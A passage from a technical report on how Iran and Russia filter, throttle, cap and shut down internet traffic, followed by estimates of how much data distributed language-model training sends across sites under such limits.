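5. The block lasted 60 seconds, and each new packet from the client restarted the clock. TCP keeps resending data that the other side has not acknowledged, so a stalled connection prolonged its own block.

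To find the affected ports, the researchers repeatedly sent the word "test" to all 65,536 ports in three rounds. They then sent correctly formed messages in five protocols to the three ports that reacted, and the SMTP (email) and SSH messages failed.

SSH still worked on its usual port, 22, so the filter was not yet a general ban on other protocols. Iran's older filters help explain its purpose. They checked domain names and keywords, and in 2020 they operated on the same three ports. The researchers' blog post, *Iran: A New Model for Censorship* (2020), explains that the new filter admitted only protocols that the older ones could check.

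The filter applied to only some destinations. The researchers tested the addresses of the 20,000 most popular websites ten times each, and 3,595 (18%) triggered it in at least eight rounds. Of these, 3,499 triggered it in all ten. Unlike the GFW's randomness test, the filter evidently did not sample connections, so retrying did not help. The researchers could not explain why it covered some addresses and not others. At Cloudflare, which hosts a large share of the web, it covered every tested address in two address blocks and none in the others.

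Connections into Iran from abroad did not trigger the filter, so outside researchers could not have found it without machines inside the country. For the same reason, it is hard to establish how long the filter stayed on. The blog post says it was still active at all six vantage points on 18 March 2020.

### June 2025: routes up, traffic down

During its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, Iran applied much stricter rules. A country can cut itself off from the internet by withdrawing its routes, the announcements that tell other networks which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to. Iran withdrew some of its routes during the 2019 protests, but in 2025 it left them in place and filtered traffic at the gateway. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) cites monitoring reports that put the resulting fall in international traffic at about 90%.

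Aryapour (2025), in *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout*, tested connections from inside the country on fixed and mobile networks. DNS, HTTP and HTTPS generally went through on their usual ports. Everything else Aryapour tried, including OpenVPN and connections to the SSH port, got no reply. Forged replies and resets always came from the same point on the route, just beyond the Iranian gateways, whichever provider carried the test.

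Aryapour does not state how many vantage points the tests used or how often they succeeded. He writes that the rules exactly match the 2020 filter, but that filter did not affect UDP or most TCP ports. If the new measurements are right, Iran had extended its list of approved protocols to the whole border. The preprint also gives the wrong title and some wrong authors for the 2020 study, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

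*Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* (Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from researchers who were already testing Iran's filters when the shutdown began, apparently from a single vantage point. Iran started blocking QUIC before the shutdown and was still blocking it afterwards. DNS over TCP stopped working only briefly beforehand and then recovered. The researchers could not reach their vantage point for about a week, until 25 June, so their measurements describe the days before and after the shutdown better than its height.

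The Internet Society's *When Networks Stay Up but Services Disappear* describes a similar sequence, based on measurements of individual services. The disruption first affected domain lookups, clock synchronisation and two VPN protocols, then spread to the web, email and file transfer. There is therefore good evidence of protocol filtering during parts of June 2025, but not that web traffic passed throughout, since the approved protocols also failed on at least some networks at the height of the shutdown.

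### January 2026 and the 86-day shutdown

On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, Iran stopped nearly all international traffic. Madory, an analyst at the monitoring company Kentik, reconstructed the sequence from traffic records. At 11:42 UTC, TIC began to withdraw its routes for IPv6, the newer address system, which normally carried less than 1% of Iran's incoming traffic. IPv4 traffic began to fall at 16:30 and had nearly stopped by 18:45, but about 98% of the IPv4 routes remained in place. Madory argues that they were left in place deliberately, because withdrawing them would have cut off everyone, while a filter can still admit selected users.

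*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) dates this shutdown to 8–25 January and a second, 86-day shutdown to 1 March–26 May. New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* gives the second as 88 days, which fits a start on 28 February, when American and Israeli airstrikes began.

The two researchers had no machine inside Iran, so they compared routing records and daily scans of the internet with their own probes from Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. From 7 to 25 April the probes tried one address in each of 4,417 Iranian address blocks, and about 97% gave no reply to any of the five cities. On 26 May, the share that replied rose from roughly 2% to 10.5% within about 18 hours. The same 430 or so blocks became reachable from all five cities while the routes hardly changed, which suggests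 a single decision at the gateway.

Most of the probed addresses still did not respond at the end of June. Many of them may never have had a machine that would respond, so this does not show that Iran kept most of its network closed. There is no earlier measurement to compare with because the probing began during the shutdown.

Scans from outside Iran gave a false picture of the recovery. In the middle of the second shutdown, the number of Iranian machines counted by a large scanning service rose sevenfold, as if Iran were gradually approving more users. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that nearly all of the increase consisted of empty replies on one UDP port, which a device at the gateway was generating even for addresses that cannot belong to any machine.

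### Who gets through

After the January shutdown, Iran restored access selectively, choosing what to allow by service, address and person rather than by protocol. Outside measurements can show that little traffic flowed but seldom who sent it, so the main source on that is field reports from Filterwatch. Its *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) lists government sites, approved news outlets, banks and shops among the first services to return, and its *Wartime Digital Isolation Irans Strategic Internet Shutdown* (2026) covers the second shutdown.

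| Rule or effect | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic recovered to only about 25% of its earlier level | From late January | Measured, from Kentik and academic monitoring data that Aceto and colleagues cite |
| WhatsApp went from generally reachable to blocked | From late January | Measured, by volunteers who ran a testing app in Iran |
| Google, Gmail, app stores, ChatGPT and GitHub worked without a VPN | From late January | Field reports from Filterwatch |
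| Members of the Tehran Chamber of Commerce could apply for access by proving their identity in person, registering fixed addresses and signing a pledge | From mid-January | Field reports |
| Selected people had unfiltered mobile access through "white SIM cards", and institutions had it at particular premises | March | Field reports from Filterwatch |
| The filter cut a TLS connection after six packets if its server name was not on an approved list | During a 2026 shutdown | One user's account, in Lantern's (2026) summary |

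Traffic data support the general claim that some users had privileged access. In *Internet and Airstrikes*, Madory found that a small flow of approved traffic continued after 28 February and changed as the government cracked down on people who shared their access. More than 48 days into the second shutdown, Madory reported in *Iran's Internet Blackout* that connections were returning for a privileged few.

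The six-packet rule has much weaker support. It is technically plausible, but nobody appears to have published a controlled test of it. If the account is accurate, the rule would have closed the main gap in a list of allowed protocols, because using HTTPS would no longer have been enough to get through.

### What the method gains and breaks

With an allowlist, the censor doesn't have to recognise tunnels. The 2020 filter needed three simple patterns and two packets per connection, with no probes and no trained classifier. According to the blog post on that filter, the method can also avoid some collateral damage. Blocking a cloud company's addresses to stop a few proxies also blocks the websites at those addresses, while a protocol filter can leave those sites working.

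The rule instead harms legitimate programs that use other protocols. When Iran tightened its rules in 2025, Aryapour found that remote administration and peer-to-peer programs had become unusable. TLS made up 89% of connections on the Colorado campus where researchers simulated the GFW's randomness test, so allowing only TLS, HTTP and DNS there would have blocked at most 11% of connections, and less if any of those were HTTP or DNS. That could still be many times the 0.6% that the GFW's rules would have blocked.

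A mistake in the list also meant that the 2020 filter recognised no genuine DNS message over TCP. DNS messages begin with a length field over TCP but not over UDP, and the filter checked for the UDP form. Bock and colleagues suspect that hardly anyone noticed because a lookup usually takes one packet from the client and the filter dropped only the second and later ones. A second lookup over the same connection would have failed.

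Iran has mostly imposed its strictest rules around elections, protests and wars, and relaxed them afterwards, which suggests the authorities consider them too damaging for ordinary times. The QUIC block that outlasted the June 2025 shutdown is an exception, but browsers can usually fall back to TLS over TCP.

The protection is also incomplete, because a country that wants a working web has to let HTTPS through. The 2020 filter checked only the type, version and length at the start of a TLS message, so Bock and colleagues expected circumvention tools that used TLS to pass. Older filters could still block such a connection if its server name was on their list.

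The 2020 filter stopped examining connections once it had accepted them. Bock and colleagues report no limit on how long an accepted connection could last or how much data it could carry, though they did not set out to test either. By that account, a large HTTPS transfer to an address with no forbidden name would have passed in 2020. In March 2026, the same transfer would have needed an approved user or destination, whatever protocol it used.

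## Russia: slowing and capping connections

Russia has thousands of privately owned internet providers and no state-controlled international gateway like the one where Iran enforces its strictest rules. For years, the state regulator, Roskomnadzor, kept a registry of banned sites and left each provider to choose how to block them.

Russia's "sovereign internet" law took effect on 1 November 2019. According to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026), the law created a control centre under the regulator, Roskomnadzor, and required every internet provider to install devices called TSPU, a Russian abbreviation for "technical means of countering threats". The Russian company RDP.RU makes the devices, and Roskomnadzor decides what they block or slow.

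Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022), in *TSPU*, measured how much this changed. They tried to reach 10,000 domains that Roskomnadzor had added to its registry since the start of 2022, using home connections at three providers. The filters that two of the providers ran themselves blocked only 1,302 and 3,943 of the domains. The TSPU devices blocked the same 9,655 at all three providers. The devices also blocked sites that were not in the registry, including Google News.

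### Devices close to the user

The researchers counted the devices from abroad by using a quirk in how TSPU devices handle fragments, the pieces into which a sender can split a packet. A TSPU device holds a packet's fragments until the last one arrives and then forwards them all, but it discards the packet if there are more than 45. By contrast, Linux accepts 64 by default, and common network equipment accepts 24 or 250. The researchers sent each Russian machine a harmless connection request in 45 fragments and another in 46. If the machine answered only the first, a TSPU device was probably on the path. Fewer than 1% of a million American machines showed the same pattern.

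The test detected a filtering device in front of 1,013,600 of about 4 million combinations of address and port in Russia, or about one in four. These were spread across 650 networks. About 70% of the time, the device was at most two hops, or routers, from the machine that answered. The counts are minimums, because the method misses devices that see only outgoing traffic and devices hidden behind shared addresses.

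Because Russia's filtering devices, called TSPU, sit near users, they can also slow domestic traffic. For example, a packet from a home in St Petersburg to a machine in Novosibirsk passes through a device near its sender. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Throttling Twitter* by opening a connection between two Russian machines that named Twitter as the destination. The devices slowed it just as they slowed connections abroad. Small providers can also send their traffic through devices that a larger carrier has installed. A 2022 study found four small providers in the city of Tyumen whose traffic passed through a single TSPU link at the state-controlled carrier Rostelecom.

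Russia's filtering devices can inspect domestic traffic, but they don't always apply the same rules to it as to foreign traffic. In March 2022 they dropped all QUIC connections to foreign servers, but only those that named particular sites within Russia.

Russian data centres were partly exempt from TSPU filtering in 2022. Servers that Xue and colleagues rented there showed little or no sign of it, while all three of their home connections were heavily censored. Machines with a port that providers use to manage home routers were also far more likely to be behind a TSPU device than machines with typical server ports. The exemption seems to have shrunk since then. In March and April 2026, Heitmann, Niere and colleagues rented machines in Moscow, St Petersburg and Novosibirsk for *On Russia's Early Introduction of QUIC SNI Censorship*, and the filter affected all three. On the route from Moscow,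 the device was at the last router before the traffic left Russia. Three machines are too few to show how many data centres the filter now covers.

TSPU devices stand directly in the path of the traffic, so they can hold back, alter or drop any packet, which makes their blocking dependable. The 2022 team sent 20,000 forbidden requests for each type of block, and on two of the three networks the devices let through fewer than 0.3%. On the third they let through up to 2.2%, probably because that route had only one device and the other routes had two. The GFW's randomness test let through most of the connections that met its criteria for blocking. However, a faulty TSPU device interrupts everything behind it. In March 2021 the St Petersburg provider OBIT had to route its traffic around the devices to restore service after outages.

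TSPU generally acts only on connections opened from inside Russia and ignores the same traffic on connections opened from abroad. The exception is devices that see only outgoing traffic, which can mistake the Russian side for the one that opened the connection. These devices may be common, since the 2022 team saw them block connections opened from abroad at 417 of the 1,136 Russian servers it tested this way.

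### Slowed by name: Twitter in 2021

On 10 March 2021 Roskomnadzor announced that it was slowing Twitter because the company had not deleted content banned in Russia. The slowdown covered all mobile services and half of fixed-line ones. According to the 2021 study, this was the first time a state had slowed a specific service nationwide as censorship.

The researchers had eight connections in Russia, seven of them affected by the slowdown. On the unaffected one, they recorded the download of a 383-kilobyte image from Twitter. They then replayed the same bytes between the seven affected connections and a server at their American university, without involving Twitter's servers. The speed settled between 130 and 150 kilobits per second. At that speed, the image takes more than 20 seconds to download. When they replayed the recording with every bit inverted, which destroyed all readable structure,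 the slowdown disappeared.

Next, the researchers replaced everything except the Client Hello with random data. The connection was slow again, so the server name in that message was enough to trigger the throttling. The devices enforced the limit in both directions by dropping every packet above the permitted rate. They tracked active connections for at least two hours but stopped tracking idle ones after about ten minutes.

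Russia initially slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com by mistake. Twitter shortens links with the domain t.co, and the first version of the rule matched any server name containing those four characters. Roskomnadzor corrected this after a little more than a day. Until 2 April, the rule for twitter.com also matched unrelated names that ended in those letters.

Volunteers across Russia submitted 34,016 speed measurements from 401 networks, which showed that the throttling was widespread. Twitter then removed 91% of the content in question, and on 17 May Russia lifted the throttling on fixed lines but kept it on mobile networks.

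When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it slowed Twitter and Facebook again, this time to between 600 and 700 bytes per second. At that speed, the same image would have taken about ten minutes to load. On 4 March it blocked both sites. In 2024 it slowed and then blocked YouTube. Heitmann and colleagues date the slowdown to July, when it began over TLS and spread to QUIC a week later, and the full block over TLS to 8 August.

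In these cases throttling came before a block, and with Twitter it also put pressure on the company. Blocking by domain name is now far more common than throttling. Of the 100,000 popular domains that Heitmann and colleagues tested in 2026, the devices blocked the same 2,644 over both TLS and QUIC.

### Sixteen kilobytes per connection

Since 9 June 2025, Russia has also limited how much data a connection can carry, depending on its destination. In *Russian Internet users are unable to access the open Internet*, Tremante and Starzak of the American company Cloudflare report that users in Russia could load only the first 16 kilobytes (10 to 14 packets) of anything on the sites Cloudflare protects. The limit applied to both ordinary TLS connections and QUIC, and Cloudflare confirmed it at five Russian providers, including Rostelecom, Megafon and MTS.

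Mediazona's *The 16‑kilobyte curtain* (2025) reports that traffic from Russia to Cloudflare, which distributes and protects up to a fifth of the world's websites, fell by half between 13 and 15 June. Very simple pages still loaded, so the internet appeared to be working. Cloudflare's data show a jump in connections that failed just after data began to flow, which fits a cut after a fixed number of bytes better than it fits congestion.

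Mediazona reports similar limits on two other foreign hosts, DigitalOcean and the German company Hetzner. Cloudflare lists the French company OVH as affected too, but does not say whether it faced the 16-kilobyte limit or some other interference. In late May, users had already found that UDP traffic to OVH was blocked, which cut off game servers on Steam.

The limit seems to depend on the destination, because it hit different protocols and many unrelated websites whose common factor was the company hosting them. This is a strong inference, but neither account describes an experiment that changed only the address. Roskomnadzor gave no explanation. Mediazona's experts think it wanted to disable the private VPN servers that many Russians rent from Hetzner and DigitalOcean without having to find each one, and to push Russian companies towards domestic hosts.

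TSPU devices were already cutting connections after a delay in 2022. When a client named certain VPN services or Google sites, the devices let five to eight more packets through before dropping everything.

The limit effectively blocks large transfers. If each connection ends after 16 kilobytes, moving one gigabyte would take more than 60,000 connections. Both accounts date from June 2025, so they don't show whether the limit still applied in late 2026.

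### Blocking a protocol: QUIC

In early March 2022, users reported that QUIC had stopped working between Russia and the rest of the world. If a client in Russia sent a UDP packet to port 443 with at least 1,001 bytes of data, and the bytes at a fixed position matched QUIC version 1, the device dropped that packet and all later packets in the flow. It kept a record of the flow for 420 seconds.

The devices blocked a protocol that they recognised. If a flow's first packet did not match the pattern, they let the flow through without examining it further. Two other QUIC versions passed for this reason.

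Hardly any researchers noticed when the ban ended. From Russian forum posts and Cloudflare's traffic statistics, Heitmann and colleagues estimate that it ended on 3 June 2022, when QUIC's share of Russian traffic to Cloudflare returned to its old level. By July 2023 at the latest, Russia had switched to blocking only forbidden server names. China's QUIC filter began doing the same at least nine months later.

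In the 2026 tests, the name filter was still operating and had spread beyond port 443. In St Petersburg and Novosibirsk it covered every port, and in Moscow it skipped about a fifth of the low-numbered ports that standard services use. It did not affect traffic that entered Russia from outside.

Mediazona also mentions filtering aimed at WireGuard, a widely used VPN protocol, and suspects that it disrupted BitTorrent too. According to Kommersant's *Сбои без правил* ("Disruptions without rules"), published in spring 2026, Roskomnadzor exempts about 75,000 corporate VPN addresses from TSPU filtering, which suggests that such filtering also affects ordinary companies. Companies submit the addresses themselves, and in return they must block banned sites and cooperate with the regulator. Roskomnadzor also warns the owners when it blocks new services and protocols.

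Russian users have also reported trouble with Shadowsocks and VMess, and these reports are harder to interpret. A device can't recognize these protocols by their headers, as it did QUIC, so it would need tests like those described for China. But many people run these tools on servers at Hetzner or DigitalOcean, where a connection could fail after 16 kilobytes whatever it contained. The cause can't be determined from user reports alone; someone would have to send the same random data to an affected host and an unaffected one, and then ordinary TLS to both.

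### Does Russia slow what it cannot identify?

In 2021, researchers studying Russia's throttling of Twitter found that scrambling a recording of throttled traffic made it fast again. In nearly the same test in Iran in 2013, a scrambled web download stalled. The Russian result contradicts the common description of Russia's filter as one that throttles any traffic it does not understand.

The researchers also found that in 2021, if a connection opened with more than 100 bytes that fitted no protocol the device knew, the device stopped inspecting the connection and did not slow it, even if a Twitter domain name followed. They thought this was a way to save computing power.

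| Measure | What triggered it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter slowdown, 2021 and 2022 | Server name | Replaced by a block on 4 March 2022 |
| YouTube slowdown, 2024 | Server name | Replaced by a block in August 2024 |
| Ban on foreign QUIC, 2022 | Known version number in the packet | Probably lifted on 3 June 2022; filtering by server name continued in April 2026 |
| UDP to OVH, 2025 | Destination, combined with UDP | Reported in May 2025; later state unclear |
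| 16-kilobyte limit, 2025 | Destination, as far as can be told | In force in June 2025; later state unclear |
| Mobile allowlist, 2026 | Destination missing from a list | In use whenever the state shuts down mobile internet |

Wherever researchers have established by experiment what triggers a slowdown or block, the trigger is a name, an address or a known protocol. The rule against OVH also broke games, and the limit on Cloudflare broke thousands of unrelated sites. To users, these side effects look like a filter that targets unfamiliar traffic, which may be where that claim comes from.

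*Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (Domańska and Wiśniewska, 2026) reports that the authorities began cutting off mobile internet in parts of Moscow and St Petersburg in March 2026. During these shutdowns, only services on an approved list, or allowlist, work. Other traffic fails even if the filter could identify it, because the filter checks only where a connection is going, unlike Iran's 2020 filter, which checked which protocol it used. Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* ("Shadayev says the limit for expanding the allowlist is near") quotes the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, as saying that the list has more than 900 services and has almost reached the limit of what operators can technically support.

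The experiments on unrecognisable traffic date from 2021 and 2022, and those from 2026 covered only QUIC and TLS with forbidden names. Roskomnadzor has since bought a machine-learning tool to find VPNs, and a model that scores traffic patterns could flag flows that match no known protocol. It is therefore unclear whether Russia now detects Shadowsocks and VMess.

### Limits that need no classifier

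Every measure so far requires the filter to detect some property of the connection, but to enforce a quota on foreign traffic, an operator only needs to know which subscriber a packet belongs to, whether the other end is abroad, and how many bytes have passed. It can determine all three however well the sender has encrypted the traffic. A VPN makes enforcement easier, because its servers are usually abroad, so even the user's visits to Russian sites count as foreign traffic.

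In March 2026 Russia's digital ministry asked mobile operators to start charging by 1 May for foreign traffic above 15 gigabytes a month, at 150 roubles per gigabyte. The operators asked for more time, and Meduza's *Russia developing fees for international internet traffic* (2026) reports that the ministry was still working out the details at the end of April. The government then postponed the fee until after the autumn parliamentary elections.

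Accounts differ on what the deputy digital minister Ivan Lebedev told parliament in July about a fee for foreign traffic. Infox.ru's *В Минцифры заявили, что россиянам не нужно будет платить за иностранный трафик* (2026) ("The digital ministry says Russians will not have to pay for foreign traffic") reported on 7 July that he had said no such fee was under consideration. In October two other outlets wrote that he had said the reverse. The Insider's *Минцифры снова обсуждает плату за зарубежный трафик* (2026) ("The digital ministry is again discussing a fee for foreign traffic") compared these accounts with the quotation published at the time and sided with the denial, which Infox.ru's same-day report also supports.

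The idea of charging for foreign traffic was back by 5 October. Kommersant's *Использование VPN может стать платным* (2026) ("Using a VPN may come at a price") describes talks about charging for more than 50 gigabytes of foreign traffic a month, on 5G networks only. Russia had launched 5G just weeks earlier, in 16 cities. One of the newspaper's sources called the plan technically impossible for the time being, because 5G traffic still runs through the older LTE network and operators cannot bill it separately. Anton Prokopenko, product director at Vigo, told CNews in *Удар по VPN* (2026) ("A blow to VPNs") that billing systems can separate 5G from LTE traffic, though perhaps not in real time. He also confirmed that an operator can count foreign traffic toward a quota by IP address, without sorting it by service.

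On 27 October Forbes Russia reported a broader proposal, under which the ministry would send all traffic from foreign domains through TSPU devices and cap how much of it each user may consume. Meduza's *Russia still hasn't found an effective way to curb VPNs* (2026) notes that, unlike the spring plan, this one apparently covers home connections and would have the state, rather than the operators, enforce the limit. The rule could become part of a bill to reform the telecommunications market. No one has published a figure for the cap. Sarkis Darbinyan, a lawyer at RKS Global, told Meduza that it was unclear whether users who reached the cap would lose their connection, get slower speeds or pay more. The ministry said it was too early to say which measures would be in the final bill.

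Neither the fee nor the national cap was in force by the end of October 2026. Funding for stronger filtering is further along, since the draft federal budget sets aside nearly 60 billion roubles for it over 2027–2029.

### Deciding what is foreign, and whose it is

Enforcing a quota on foreign traffic requires a way to tell it apart from domestic traffic. The ministry refers to foreign domains, but Meduza expects it to rely on IP addresses, because Russian networks have had to report theirs to Roskomnadzor since 2019. An IP address reveals little about who runs a service. In Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry considers limiting foreign internet traffic for Russian users* (2026), a technical expert at RKS Global says that a Russian site hosted abroad would count as foreign and a server rented in Russia as domestic.

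VPN companies could get around such a rule by renting servers inside Russia, but in the summer of 2026 the state banned Russian hosting companies from serving them. It also plans a register of customers caught running VPNs, who would be unable to rent from a Russian host for a year. These measures shift the work of identifying VPNs from the filter to the hosting companies, which know who their customers are.

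The other difficulty is attributing traffic to individual subscribers, because thousands of them often share one public address. According to iXBT's *В России могут ввести лимиты на зарубежный интернет-трафик* (2026) ("Russia may introduce limits on foreign internet traffic"), TSPU devices sit at the outer edge of providers' networks and see traffic only after subscribers' addresses have been merged into the shared one, so providers would have to report their subscribers' connections to the state in real time. However, Roskomnadzor had told providers to install the devices on the subscribers' side of the shared address, and in measurements from 2021 and 2022, the first device was within a few hops of the user on every connection tested. A device on the subscribers' side could count each subscriber's bytes itself. The difficulty therefore depends on how many providers followed the instruction,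 but the 2022 scan could not count devices installed that way.

### Who would pay

The spring tariff would have separated VPN users from everyone else fairly well. The consultancy Strategy Partners estimates that the average Russian subscriber used about 24 gigabytes of mobile data a month in 2025. iXBT cites industry estimates that about a third of traffic comes from services that run through foreign addresses, such as Telegram, app stores, games and system updates. That is about 8 gigabytes for the average subscriber, well under the limit of 15. If the same subscriber kept a VPN on all month, all 24 gigabytes would count as foreign, and the 9 above the limit would cost 1,350 roubles. With a limit of 50 gigabytes, few people would pay anything, because only 13.8% of subscribers use that much mobile data of any kind.

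These are averages, and a quota cannot distinguish a VPN from any other heavy use of a foreign server. Someone who downloads large games would pay the same charges as a VPN user. Every legitimate transfer above the limit is a false positive, and reducing these false positives requires a higher limit or a list of exceptions, not a better algorithm.

Companies face a different risk, because their traffic differs from a household's. Many Russian firms use foreign clouds, and some of their own websites load fonts, images or video from abroad. Leonid Konik of ComNews Research, quoted in UA.News' *Russia is preparing to impose restrictions on international internet traffic* (2026), adds that data between two Russian points can travel through another country, so a limit on international traffic could also disrupt domestic connections. The 75,000 exempt VPN addresses show that Roskomnadzor can make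 exceptions for business, but Darbinyan says nobody knows whether the cap would have any.

The 16-kilobyte limit has already hurt Russian companies that relied on Cloudflare for protection against floods of hostile traffic. They had to go without that protection or move to domestic services, which Mediazona describes as more expensive and less capable.

The Russian provider Dom.ru already limits home subscribers by volume under its own rules, whether their traffic is foreign or domestic. Once subscribers in St Petersburg, Samara and Yekaterinburg have used 3 terabytes in a month, it slows their connections to 50 megabits per second for the rest of that month. Komersant's *Russia has begun throttling home internet speeds* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Russian state-controlled media, dates the rule to February 2026. Dom.ru's parent company says that such volumes mostly do not come from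 personal use.

Three terabytes a month is an average of about 9 megabits per second, so a 100-megabit connection running constantly at only a tenth of its capacity will reach Dom.ru's threshold before the month is out. The provider doesn't need to know what the subscriber is sending to apply the limit. The reduced speed still allows about half a terabyte a day, so a subscriber who passes the limit halfway through the month can move another 8 terabytes before it ends. Dom.ru's rule is therefore mild next to the state's proposals.

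## How much data distributed training sends

How much Dom.ru's limit or Russia's proposed quotas would affect a training site would depend on the amount of data the site moves, which can vary by a factor of thousands with the training method.

### Why the sites exchange data

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In each step, the program runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and calculates how to change every parameter to reduce the error. The result is the gradient, which has one number per parameter. An optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust the parameters slightly. A large run takes tens of thousands of steps or more.

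The simplest way to train across several sites is data parallelism, in which every site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. Without communication between sites, the copies would differ after one step, and each would learn from only part of the text. In conventional training, the sites therefore average their gradients at every step and all apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical.

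Sites often average their gradients in a ring, where each one passes pieces of the gradient to the next until all of them have the full average. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system built by the company Pluralis Research, notes that a ring moves about twice the size of the gradient across each site's link. For ten billion parameters at four bytes each, that is nearly 80 gigabytes per step. The transfer would take about 35 minutes at 300 megabits per second, while a step inside a data centre can take less than a second. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, training a model with 671 billion parameters this way would take 5,000 years at typical upload speeds of around 60 megabits per second.

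### Exchanging after many steps

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which lets the sites work alone for many steps between exchanges:

1. All sites start with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains on its own text for a fixed number of steps, *H*.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones. The difference summarises everything it learned in those steps.
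4. The sites average their differences, and a second optimiser applies the average to the shared starting point. This optimiser carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which works much better than plain averaging.

The method divides total traffic by *H*. It doesn't lower the peak, because the sites still send everything at once when they exchange (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). In an early test with four sites and a model of 1.1 billion parameters, the exchanges took only 6.9% of the training time (*OpenDiLoCo*, 2024). *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (July 2026) describes the final quality as comparable to that of exchanging at every step.

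Developers disagree about how large *H* can be. Steffen Cruz of the company Macrocosmos considers training stable with up to 500 steps between exchanges. The developers of Covenant-72B, one of the largest models trained over the internet, used 30 steps and say that 100 steps make the model worse.

Newer variants also spread out the traffic. Decoupled DiLoCo divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at every step, so each fragment is exchanged once every 24 steps. Each exchange may take up to two steps while training continues. Up to two fragments are therefore in transit at any time, and the sites send data at a nearly constant rate instead of in bursts. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) keeps the copies of the model close to one another instead of averaging them exactly, which suits slow consumer connections where an exact exchange may fail.

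### Calculating the traffic

For any of these methods, the traffic in one direction follows from two formulas:

data per exchange = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ compression factor

average rate = data per exchange ÷ time between exchanges

Training programs usually calculate gradients at two or four bytes per number and can round them to one byte before sending. Rounding is a form of compression, so including it in both the bytes per parameter and the compression factor would count it twice.

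Suppose a model has ten billion parameters and a site sends one byte for each, or 10 gigabytes per exchange. If the sites exchange data every 40 minutes, the average rate is 80 gigabits divided by 2,400 seconds, or 33 megabits per second. If training stops during each exchange, a faster exchange wastes less time, and sending the same data in 4 minutes takes 333 megabits per second. With 36 exchanges a day, the site sends 360 gigabytes. Compressing the data another 100-fold reduces this to 3.6 gigabytes a day, which would still use up the 15 gigabytes a month in Russia's spring proposal in just over four days.

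The example counts one copy of the data in one direction. In a ring of *N* sites, each site sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times that amount and receives as much as it sends. The factor is 1 for two sites and close to 2 for a dozen or more.

A larger model doesn't necessarily raise the average data rate. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the data per exchange, but the same hardware needs about twice as long per step, so exchanges happen half as often. Avraham and colleagues make this argument for their own system. Adding hardware to a site does raise the rate. If a hundred times as many processors did the 40 minutes of work in 24 seconds, the site would send 10 gigabytes every 24 seconds, an average of 3.3 gigabits per second. The operator could avoid the increase by processing more text per step or exchanging less often.

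Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers an extreme case, a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run that trains a model with 72 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, each exchange would be 72 terabytes. By the same formula, one exchange every 40 minutes would average 240 gigabits per second. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in such a project to go to generating synthetic data and to reinforcement learning, which are easier to spread across sites.

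### Splitting the model itself

In data parallelism, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that a participant in the Covenant-72B run needed equipment that rents for about $50 an hour. In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds only a few of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next participant. Cruz estimates that joining such a run costs as little as $1.25 an hour.

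The traffic then comes from activations, which the sites exchange for every piece of text, forwards through the layers to make a prediction and backwards to calculate the gradient. In the model that Pluralis trained, the activations for a single text of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) amount to 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis built the model so that its activations could be compressed 100-fold without losing information. Macrocosmos compressed activations 64-fold, from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes per transfer.

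Several participants usually hold copies of the same layers, so they also have to average their parameters periodically. Pluralis averages a different 5% of the parameters every 20 steps while training continues.

### Runs over the internet

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first ten-billion-parameter model that participants on several continents trained together. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) summarises Google's tests between its own data centres. In a press release written to claim a record, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) describes a model it trained in 2025 with technology developed with China Mobile.

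| Run | Parameters | Sites | Exchange | Compression | Link speeds | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, October–November 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines on three continents | Every 38 minutes | 4× | 500 Mbit/s to 4 Gbit/s | Tailscale, a VPN based on WireGuard |
| DiLoCoX-107B, July 2025 | 107 billion | — | — | 357× overall | 1 Gbit/s | — |
| Covenant-72B, reported March 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 at a time | Every 20 minutes | 146× | Stated limits of 110 Mbit/s up, 500 down | Cloudflare storage |
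| Google, reported April 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions | One fragment per step | — | 2 to 5 Gbit/s | Links between data centres |
| Pluralis-8B, May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | About 60 contributors at a time, plus company machines | Constant activations; averaging about every 16 minutes | 100× for activations | Median of 703 Mbit/s down | Direct connections (libp2p) |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 48 processors in five US data centres | Constant activations; averaging after every 100 minutes of training | 64× for activations | Median of 856 Mbit/s up, 1,322 down | Own peer-to-peer protocol |

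Other runs also trained models over the internet. According to Lidin and colleagues, the Consilience run trained a 40-billion-parameter model with a method that exchanges compressed updates at every step. An earlier public run by Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics processors around the world.

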